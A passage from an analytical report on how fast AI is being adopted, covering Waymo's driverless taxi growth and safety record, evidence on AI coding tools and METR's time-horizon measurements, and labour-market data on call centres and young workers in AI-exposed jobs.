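| Phoenix | 400 | over 500 | over 900 km² |
| Austin | 100 | over 300 | over 390 km² |
| Atlanta | 36 | over 200 | over 260 km² |

Miami had about 200 cars, and the newer cities had between a few dozen and about 100 each. So the whole fleet was at least 3,600 cars, about twice its size a year earlier.

Rides have grown at a similar pace. Alphabet reported more than 150,000 paid rides a week in October 2024. Waymo gave the figure as more than 400,000 in February 2026. For the autumn, the best data come from California, where Hubbard puts September's rides at about 357,000 a week. California had nearly 60 per cent of the cars. If the others were equally busy, the national total was about 600,000 a week. The true figure may be lower, since new cities probably start slowly. On that estimate, rides quadrupled in 23 months:

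4^(12/23) − 1 ≈ 1.06, or growth of about 106 per cent a year.

Growth in rides shows signs of slowing. Waymo's annual total more than tripled in 2025, to 15 million rides, whereas California's September figure was 50 per cent higher than a year earlier. New cities now account for much of the growth. Waymo is also behind its expansion plan. In February, when it served six metropolitan areas, it said $16 billion of new investment would help it expand into more than 20 further cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. By 30 October it had added about nine in the United States.

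Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, or over 340 million miles an hour on average. Waymo's cars have driven 300 million miles in the company's entire history, less than Americans drive in an hour.

Driverless service can also shrink. Waymo took its cars off motorways on 19 May 2026 after several safety incidents and began returning them only at the end of July. Its California rides fell from a peak of about 330,000 a week in April to an average of 288,000 a week in July and August, then recovered as motorway access returned. Airports have opened to Waymo one at a time, with San Antonio's among the latest.

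Money also limits how fast the service can grow. In the third quarter, 47.9 per cent of Waymo's Californian miles had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1 per cent in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet had outgrown summer demand, or that cars were moving into position to serve new areas. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in that quarter on revenue of $372 million. Both figures include other businesses, but Hong notes that Waymo has also begun to borrow, taking a $5 billion loan in October. Investors evidently expect the losses to end, and if they stopped expecting that, the service could shrink no matter how well the cars drove.

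Waymo's American competitors are much smaller. Brooks found in mid-2026 that Tesla's cars still carried a human driver or had one following in another car. By late October Tesla's zone in Houston covered about 250 square miles. Amazon's Zoox runs purpose-built cars without steering wheels in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Waymo's closest rival in volume is Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, which passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, not far behind Waymo at the time.

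### Whether the cars are safer

The most detailed comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo's own researchers, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, who published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. For human drivers, they used police crash records from the same areas, excluding motorways, weighting the figures towards the streets where Waymo drove most, and adjusting for unreported injuries. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.

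A separate study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims, which depend on who was at fault. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims.

Waymo stood to gain from both results, but the crash data are public and the differences are too big for small errors of method to explain. The results still have limits. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a sober, careful driver would compare better with Waymo's cars. There were too few deaths to analyse separately. The crash comparison covered only ordinary streets, so it couldn't have been used to predict the trouble on motorways in 2026.

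More recent figures from California suggest that the cars have kept improving. Waymo reported 201 collisions there in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although it drove 18 per cent more miles. The rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles was the lowest in seven quarters. It cannot be compared with human crash rates, because the regulator counts any contact and few drivers report minor scrapes.

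### Resistance in cities and states

The worst setback so far followed an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and a Cruise car then dragged her along the road. Cruise was not open with officials about the accident, and California suspended its permit. The cars had already annoyed people in the city by causing traffic jams and getting in the way of emergency crews, as the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) recounts.

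Waymo now faces some of that hostility. Its cars contributed to hours of congestion across the north of San Francisco on 4 July 2026, when crowds came to see the fireworks. In 2025, Boston councillors proposed requiring a human safety operator in every driverless car, which would remove the benefit of not needing a driver. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York proposed allowing commercial driverless services outside New York City, but she dropped the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature.

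The dispute is partly about jobs, and drivers have good reason to worry. Data from the analytics firm Gridwise, cited in Tidmarsh's *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (2026), indicate that Los Angeles ride-hailing drivers have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. Waymo may not be the whole cause, because other things changed in the city over the same period.

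Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, treat opposition to driverless cars as an example of defending the status quo to the public's detriment, since the cars are safer than human drivers. The evidence on injuries supports them. But the cars can still block fire engines, and a city can object to this without being mistaken about crash rates. The cars also make work for police and fire departments. Waymo has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its vehicles.

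Who has the authority to decide has mattered as much as the strength of the objections. In California, state agencies issue the permits, and in August 2026 one of them approved Waymo's expansion to 18 counties regardless of individual cities' views. A driverless-taxi company refused in Boston can go to Nashville instead, so local opposition slows deployment and makes it uneven but doesn't stop it. Radiology had no similar alternative, because Medicare's payment rule applies across the United States.

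### What current growth implies for 2030

Experts expect driverless cars to matter in 2030 mainly as taxis. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI specialists what share of American ride-hailing trips would be driverless by 2030. Their median forecast was 20 per cent, compared with an actual share of 0.27 per cent at the end of 2024.

Waymo's growth so far is roughly on course for a 20 per cent share of ride-hailing by the end of 2030. If rides have quadrupled while the ride-hailing market has stayed about the same size, the share is now near 1 per cent. It would have to double every year to reach 20 per cent in the little over four years that remain. At California's recent growth rate of 50 per cent a year, it would reach only about 6 per cent. The slower path looks more likely if growth follows an S-curve, though new cities could keep the national rate above California's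 for some time.

Even a 20 per cent share of ride-hailing would leave human drivers with nearly all the traffic, because ride-hailing is a small part of American driving. Forecasters who expected general use by 2020 were wrong by a wide margin, and nothing in the present figures suggests general use by 2030 either. The case that driverless cars will always be confined to certain cities is weaker. In January 2026 Brooks pointed out that Waymo had not promised service in any city that regularly gets heavy snow, but Waymo opened in Denver that September.

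## Software development: the fastest adoption so far

Software development is the strongest case for fast deployment because a programmer can start using a new AI model on the day of its release, while driverless taxis spread city by city. It also shows what slows AI down when most of the usual obstacles are missing.

### Amodei's forecast about code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how it should work with existing code and whether its design was secure. He expected AI to take over those jobs too, but gave no date.

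He didn't say whose code he meant, but the forecast seems to have come roughly true at Anthropic, though late. Seven months after he made it, several articles reported that he had said AI already wrote 90 per cent of the company's code. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, disputed this in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* In January 2026, Fortune (2026) judged the forecast largely true of Anthropic, which had said that its Claude model wrote almost all of Claude Cowork, a new product. That evidence is fairly thin, because writing a new product is easier for AI than changing a large body of old code.

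The percentages reported for Google and the wider industry measure different things. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's figure and a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which makes tools for checking code. Cross (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, reports a survey by JetBrains, which sells programming tools.

| Whose code | Date | AI's share | What the figure counts |
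|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Autumn 2025 | 50% | New code generated by AI |
| Google | April 2026 | 75% | New code generated by AI and approved by engineers |
| Most businesses (Fortune) | January 2026 | 20–40% | Code written by AI |
| Sonar's respondents | 2025 | 42% | Their estimates of code that AI generated or "significantly assisted" |
| JetBrains' respondents | 2026 | 47% | Code generated entirely by AI |

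The forecast was clearly wrong for the industry as a whole. A year after AI was supposed to be writing 90 per cent of code, its share was probably below half. But that share had risen from almost nothing in about three years, far faster than electric motors or driverless taxis spread.

Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that 99.8 per cent of its employees' AI output came from Codex, the company's coding agent. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) The figure compares Codex with ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how much code people wrote themselves.

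Even when measured well, the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of labour saved. Suppose a team keeps writing 1,000 lines a week by hand while its AI tools add 9,000 more. AI now writes 90 per cent of the code, but nobody has less work. The extra lines might be valuable features, or tests and temporary scripts that nobody would have written before. For the same reason, the share of code is weak evidence about jobs for young developers.

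### METR's trials with experienced developers

METR ran the best-known experiment on whether AI makes programmers faster, published as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of about five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from these projects, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which typically took an hour or two.

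METR then decided at random, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because every developer did some tasks with AI and some without, differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI (95 per cent confidence interval: roughly 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

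These developers knew their projects very well, which left less for an assistant to add. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading and correcting its work. People still cite the slowdown, as *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* does, but it was measured with early-2025 tools and experts working on familiar code. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is the more lasting finding, because most evidence on AI and programming still comes from programmers' own estimates of the time they save.

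METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By February 2026 it had concluded that the design no longer worked. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less, but neither result ruled out zero effect.

Developers had become unwilling to work without AI, which made the trial less reliable. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did told METR they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, a trial that includes only the rest will show no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. Some developers now ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

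METR therefore thought the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. The refusals show how much developers valued the tools, but developers in early 2025 had valued them too, even though the tools were slowing them down. METR (2026) has since tried other methods, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

### From one hour to 27

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measures what it can do without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then runs the model on all of them and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

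p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the time horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The increase from one hour in early 2025 to 27 hours implies slightly slower growth, with a doubling about every four months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

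Extrapolating is then simple. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows in a year by a factor of

2^(12/d) = 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, which depends on the years a forecaster chooses to fit. The table starts from 27 hours and applies METR's doubling-time estimates for different periods.

| Period fitted | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in November 2027 |
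|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 98 hours |
| 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 187 hours |
| 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17 times | 470 hours |
| November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 10 times | 272 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 272 hours is nearly seven weeks of skilled work. Even the slowest row gives more than two weeks.

The length of the time horizons is less certain than their growth rate. In the January 2026 version, METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the other 26. A later correction to its statistical model cut some recent horizons by up to 20 per cent (METR, 2026). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every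 variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the current rate it would move the forecast date of any milestone by only about four months.

A tenfold increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Beyond half an hour, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to the straight line that METR assumes, which means this objection applies mainly to past progress.

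### What the horizon leaves out

An agent that succeeds 50 per cent of the time is no use to a firm that can't tell which results are wrong. The formula above also gives the horizon for 80 per cent success, which is h × 4^(−1/β). If β is 1, that is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, so 27 hours becomes less than seven. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon further. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could "reliably" do some coding tasks of about half an hour, when METR's 50 per cent horizon was already more than five hours.

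Performance in daily work is lower still. OpenAI has estimated how often its agents finish tasks from its own researchers without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the results, grouped by how long a human would need for each task.

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
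| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to the midpoints of those two groups gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This calculation is crude, since two points are the minimum for such a curve, but the gap between 2.2 hours and 27 hours is far too large for the method to explain.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the same complaint more forcefully. He compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from the models' general benchmark scores. At 80 per cent success, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the most capable models, the estimated horizons are 133 times as long as those in OpenAI's work, which implies that its agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

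Some of the difference comes from the tasks. A benchmark task has a complete description and a known solution, while a researcher may delegate a task that is vague or turns out to be impossible. Naam accepts that the objection about impossible tasks is reasonable. OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated during the year, so the figures don't show how much the models alone improved.

The rate of improvement matters more than the gap. If agents improved at real work as fast as METR's trend, they would close even a 133-fold gap in about 25 months. On the rough calculation above, the 50 per cent horizon in OpenAI's real work doubled about every five months, which is still fast, though slower than METR's 3.6 months. The 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, although these figures are less certain because they require extending the curve well below two hours. Naam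 also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly than in the forecasts. So the agents have probably improved faster at occasionally finishing long jobs than at reliably finishing short ones, and businesses need that reliability before they can stop checking the agents' work.

Epoch AI, a research group, looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Even within programming, agents' performance varies by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on the training of new models but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models.

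The horizon also doesn't include the cost of running a model or of fitting its work into everything else. In October, the typical OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at customer prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. At $2,400 a day, a year of 250 working days comes to $600,000. OpenAI presumably pays much less for its own models, but few other employers could afford that for every programmer.

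### Why so little stood in the way

AI use spread among programmers in about three years. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that 44 per cent of developers in the company's annual survey used AI tools in 2023 and 62 per cent soon afterwards. JetBrains found that 90 per cent of the developers it surveyed used coding agents every week in 2026. The surveys reached different people, and JetBrains' customers may be unusually keen on AI, but the growth is too large for sampling to explain.

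Programmers had several advantages over radiologists and taxi companies. Their work was already text on a computer. Professional teams also normally keep automatic tests that run whenever someone changes the code and catch many mistakes. If a bad change gets past the tests, the team can often restore the previous version within minutes, but there is no equivalent way to undo a driverless car's mistake.

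The law did little to slow adoption either. In most countries anyone may write software for a living, and software licences commonly disclaim responsibility for errors. Code inside aircraft or medical devices is an exception because regulators must approve the product, so AI should meet some of the same resistance there as it did in radiology.

The users could also adapt the tool themselves. A hospital that wants to connect an AI model to its records has to hire programmers, whereas programmers can write the connection over a weekend, increasingly with the model's help. Here AI has visibly removed an obstacle to its own use. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), several teams at the company used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took their problems to agents, and one team stopped holding the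 sessions.

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found that coding accounted for 36 per cent of use on Claude's website, far more than programmers' share of the workforce. Businesses that connected their own software to Claude also used it heavily for coding, and capability seemed to influence what they used it for more than cost did. The report also suggests that some firms will have to modernise their data and reorganise before AI can do complex work for them. Good code repositories already contain much of the information an AI model needs, while few sales departments have records that complete.

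### Where the delay moved

Writing code is only part of making software. Suppose it takes a share c of a team's time, AI makes that part k times as fast, and checking the AI's work adds a share r. The whole job then takes

1 − c + c/k + r

of the time it took before. If c is 30 per cent and AI triples the speed of writing, the team saves 20 per cent of its time, provided that checking adds nothing. If checking adds 20 per cent, the saving disappears. Even instant, flawless code would save this team only 30 per cent.

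Records from software teams fit this pattern. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more code changes into their products, but reviewing a change took 91 per cent longer. Bugs per developer rose by 9 per cent, and Faros found no measurable improvement for companies as a whole. These teams had chosen to use AI, so the comparison can't prove that AI caused the differences, and the agents of 2026 are much better. Still, we would expect reviews to take longer when AI lets developers produce more code without a matching increase in reviewers' capacity.

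Automatic tests catch only some of the problems reviewers look for. METR had open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, review AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The maintainers rejected about half, mostly for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). A team that merged every change that passed would therefore build up code that was hard for its own members to maintain.

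Security is a worse gap, because a program can do everything its users want and still be open to attack. In 2025 the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks, and 45 per cent of the results contained a known type of vulnerability. Newer models may well do better, but they also produce far more code, so the number of flaws could rise even while the rate falls.

Developers now report smaller time savings from AI. Atlassian, which makes project management software, asks them every year how much time AI saves. In its 2026 survey, the share reporting at least ten hours a week fell from 68 per cent to 26 per cent, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Only 28 per cent noticed clearly less friction in their work than before AI. Better tools are unlikely to save people less time, so perhaps the respondents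 changed, or developers no longer count savings they now take for granted. But engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers on managing and correcting AI output, which suggests that some of the work had moved up to them. *Faster code is not the same as better software delivered sooner* (Hale, 2026) covers another industry report with the similar conclusion that companies mostly use AI to write code faster and haven't sped up the rest of the process.

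Humans intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in the six months before September 2026. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

Deciding what to build is one of those tasks, and so far people still mostly do it themselves. High-level planning accounted for a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgment and credited humans with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex had helped produce some of the key insights behind the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

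## Customer service and entry-level work: what the job data show

If AI can replace workers quickly in any field, it should be able to do so in customer service. The work consists of talking and writing, no law reserves it for qualified staff, and a wrong answer about a phone bill seldom does lasting harm. Employers also decide whether to use AI, often so that they can employ fewer people, whereas programmers mostly chose AI tools for themselves.

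### Early forecasts and Klarna's partial reversal

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2025 that customer support would be "totally gone". Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasts this remark with the industry's continued growth in the Philippines. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects customer service jobs to decline between 2024 and 2034, even as total employment grows by 3.1 per cent, according to Contact Center Pipeline (2025). *AI shakes up the call center industry* mentions forecasts of call-centre job losses over the next decade that range from a few per cent to half.

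Employers have a financial motive to replace call center workers with AI. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of a call answered by a person at $2 to $10 and predicts that AI will answer it for pennies.

The best-known test of replacing customer service agents with AI is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, equivalent, it said, to the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. But it kept the assistant, and late in 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. People who cite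 Klarna as proof that replacement failed tend to omit this. The LessWrong essay mentions a few other well-known companies that dismissed call-centre staff and soon rehired them. It attributes this to technology that was not yet good enough and to customers' strong preference for talking to a person.

### Fewer call-centre jobs worldwide, more in the Philippines

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published by the workforce data company Revelio Labs in October 2026, reports that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of the company's 70 quarterly readings, which go back to 2009, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

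The decline began in high-income countries, at about the time chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment had followed the same trend as other office and administrative work until ChatGPT appeared. Since then it has stalled or fallen while the rest of white-collar work has kept growing. This divergence is better evidence for AI's involvement than the 5.3 per cent figure, because a general slump in office hiring would have affected call centres and other office work alike.

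A fall of 5.3 per cent over about two and a half years is roughly 2 per cent a year. Call centres can shrink at that rate without dismissing anybody, because about half of customer service agents leave within a year. A centre with 100 agents would lose about 50 in a year and hire 48. Few agents would lose their jobs to AI, and the people affected would mostly be job seekers who were not hired.

Revelio also traced where call-centre workers in middle-income countries went when they changed jobs. Only 10.8 per cent moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. With turnover this high, many would have left even without AI, so their moves are better evidence of the options open to former agents than of the effects of AI.

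The trend appears to be the opposite in the Philippines, one of the industry's main centres. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites trade association figures showing that contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million. The association has an interest in reporting growth, and its figures cover work other than answering calls. Even so, growth of nearly 4 per cent is hard to reconcile with a collapse.

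Both trends can be real, because a shrinking worldwide industry can still move work to cheaper countries. AI may help it do so. An early AI translation feature on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 per cent, according to research that Fortune reported in May 2026. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suspects that language tools now make it easier to trade labour across borders too. Companies in the Philippines may also have cut some jobs while adding others, and might have hired more without AI. The Philippine industry has lowered its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million. J. C. Punongbayan, the economist who wrote the Straits Times article, thinks this partly corrects an over-ambitious target and doesn't by itself show that AI is cutting jobs.

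Whether the growth lasts depends on the number of calls. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance raised the number of problems that support workers solved per hour by 15 per cent. Solving the same number of problems would then take 13 per cent fewer workers (1 − 1/1.15). In radiology, doctors ordered more scans when reading them became cheaper. The LessWrong essay argues that customer service has no similar unmet demand. This seems mostly right, since people call when something has gone wrong, and making calls cheaper doesn't cause more problems. The Philippines can still gain work from other countries, but a bill in the US Congress and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission would discourage companies from sending calls abroad.

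### Young workers in exposed jobs

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a much broader forecast in May 2025. He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years (cited in Humlum and Vestergaard, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026).

Payroll records provide the most discussed evidence that something like this has begun. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They divide occupations into five groups by *exposure*, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could help someone do in half the time or less.

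Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups. In the other three it grew by about 10 per cent. The headline result is the ratio of the two:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81, a shortfall of 19 per cent.

The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. It measures how far one group of young workers has fallen behind another, so it does not mean that 19 per cent of the jobs have gone. It may also exaggerate the loss, because a graduate who can't find work as a junior programmer and takes a less exposed job lowers the count in one group and raises it in the other.

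Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, charts this split by age for customer service representatives. Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people, since the rate at which young workers left exposed jobs fell. Base pay hardly changed. The job losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Employment has been flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

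Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes for knowledge from books and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the link between book knowledge and weak hiring is no longer statistically significant once they control for the share of graduates in each occupation.

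### Weaker signs in national data

ADP's clients don't represent the whole American economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their ADP results with a large Census Bureau survey for 2022 to 2024. In the ADP data, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind those in the least exposed fifth. In the survey they fell behind by only 2 points, which is compatible with no gap. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree mainly about education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey.

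Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used two other public sources and a stricter comparison. They measured how far young workers' employment in exposed jobs had fallen behind their employment in other jobs, then subtracted the same difference for older workers. This removes anything that affects exposed jobs equally at every age. They also applied the method to two earlier recessions. Their main estimates, converted from logarithms, are as follows.

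| Data and period | Relative change for young workers in exposed jobs |
|---|---|
| Employer records, 2000 to early 2004 | −15% |
| Employer records, 2007 to early 2011 | −18% |
| Employer records, 2021–22 to late 2025 | −16% |
| Household survey, to September 2026 | −12% |

The household estimate shrinks to about −2 per cent, and loses statistical significance, if every combination of occupation and state counts equally. The first two rows are a bigger problem for the AI explanation, because they show that young workers in these industries suffered just as much in earlier episodes, when no chatbot was involved. But in those episodes exposed industries also shed older workers, whereas this time older workers' employment seems to have risen slightly. ADP's firms were also growing overall, so an ordinary recession can't explain the recent figure.

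Unemployment data show even less sign of an effect from AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined June to August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The conclusion was the same when those who wanted a job but had stopped looking were counted. Yale's Budget Lab, which tracks the whole American labour market, found no clear relationship in June 2026 between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to The Straits Times. An earlier round of the same work, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, found that the mix of occupations stayed mostly stable over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

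Total unemployment is an imprecise measure of AI's effect on entry-level work because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of ADP's sample, and a young person who settles for a worse job counts as employed.

### The Danish records

Unlike the American studies, Humlum and Vestergaard's study has data on which workers use AI. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations that included customer support and software development. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, so the researchers could compare chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived.

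They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2 per cent. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect. Most users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, which helps explain why their hours didn't fall.

Denmark had the same decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations, but firms that encouraged chatbot use were no more likely to have cut young staff than firms that didn't. This is the strongest single piece of evidence against the AI explanation, and any argument for that explanation based on the 19 per cent figure needs to account for it.

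There are two partial explanations for the difference between the Danish and American findings. First, the Danish records stop in December 2024, before AI agents were very useful, while the American gap kept widening until mid-2026. Second, comparing firms that use chatbots with firms that don't misses effects common to both groups. If a firm without chatbots loses customers to a rival that has them, or stops hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer, both groups shrink and the comparison shows no effect.

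### Interest rates, the pandemic and offshoring

A study that compares occupations can separate AI from another cause only if the other cause affects a different set of occupations. Interest rates largely meet this condition. American rates began to rise in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, but the jobs most sensitive to them include construction, where AI exposure is low. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate for the most exposed young workers barely changed. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. But their sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs. Meng and Chen could not rule out interest rates as the cause with their own data.

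Over-hiring in the pandemic explains part of the fall but not its later stages. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI was about 13 percentage points higher, relative to the least exposed jobs, than in 2018 and 2019. That gain had disappeared by November 2022. If firms were only correcting their over-hiring, the decline should have stopped then, but it continued for another three and a half years, by about 18 points. Leaving out technology firms, which had hired especially freely, makes only a small difference.

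Offshoring is harder to separate from AI in call centres, since both remove the same American jobs. Revelio's worldwide count helps because moving a job from Ohio to Manila lowers the American total but leaves the world total roughly unchanged, so offshoring can't easily account for a global decline. For other occupations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller or receptionist, and found the same pattern among young workers.

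Remote work may also have hurt young people by making them harder to train. *The Broken Ladder*, a 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler based on online professional profiles, found that much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring disappeared once they accounted for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this in the payroll data. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work, so the question is still open.

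Of all the controls, education reduces the main estimate most. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves it, from 18 per cent to 9. This adjustment may be needed because schooling disrupted by the pandemic could have made recent graduates less employable, and graduates fill most of the exposed jobs. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect. The true figure could lie anywhere between 9 and 18 per cent, and payroll data alone won't narrow that range.

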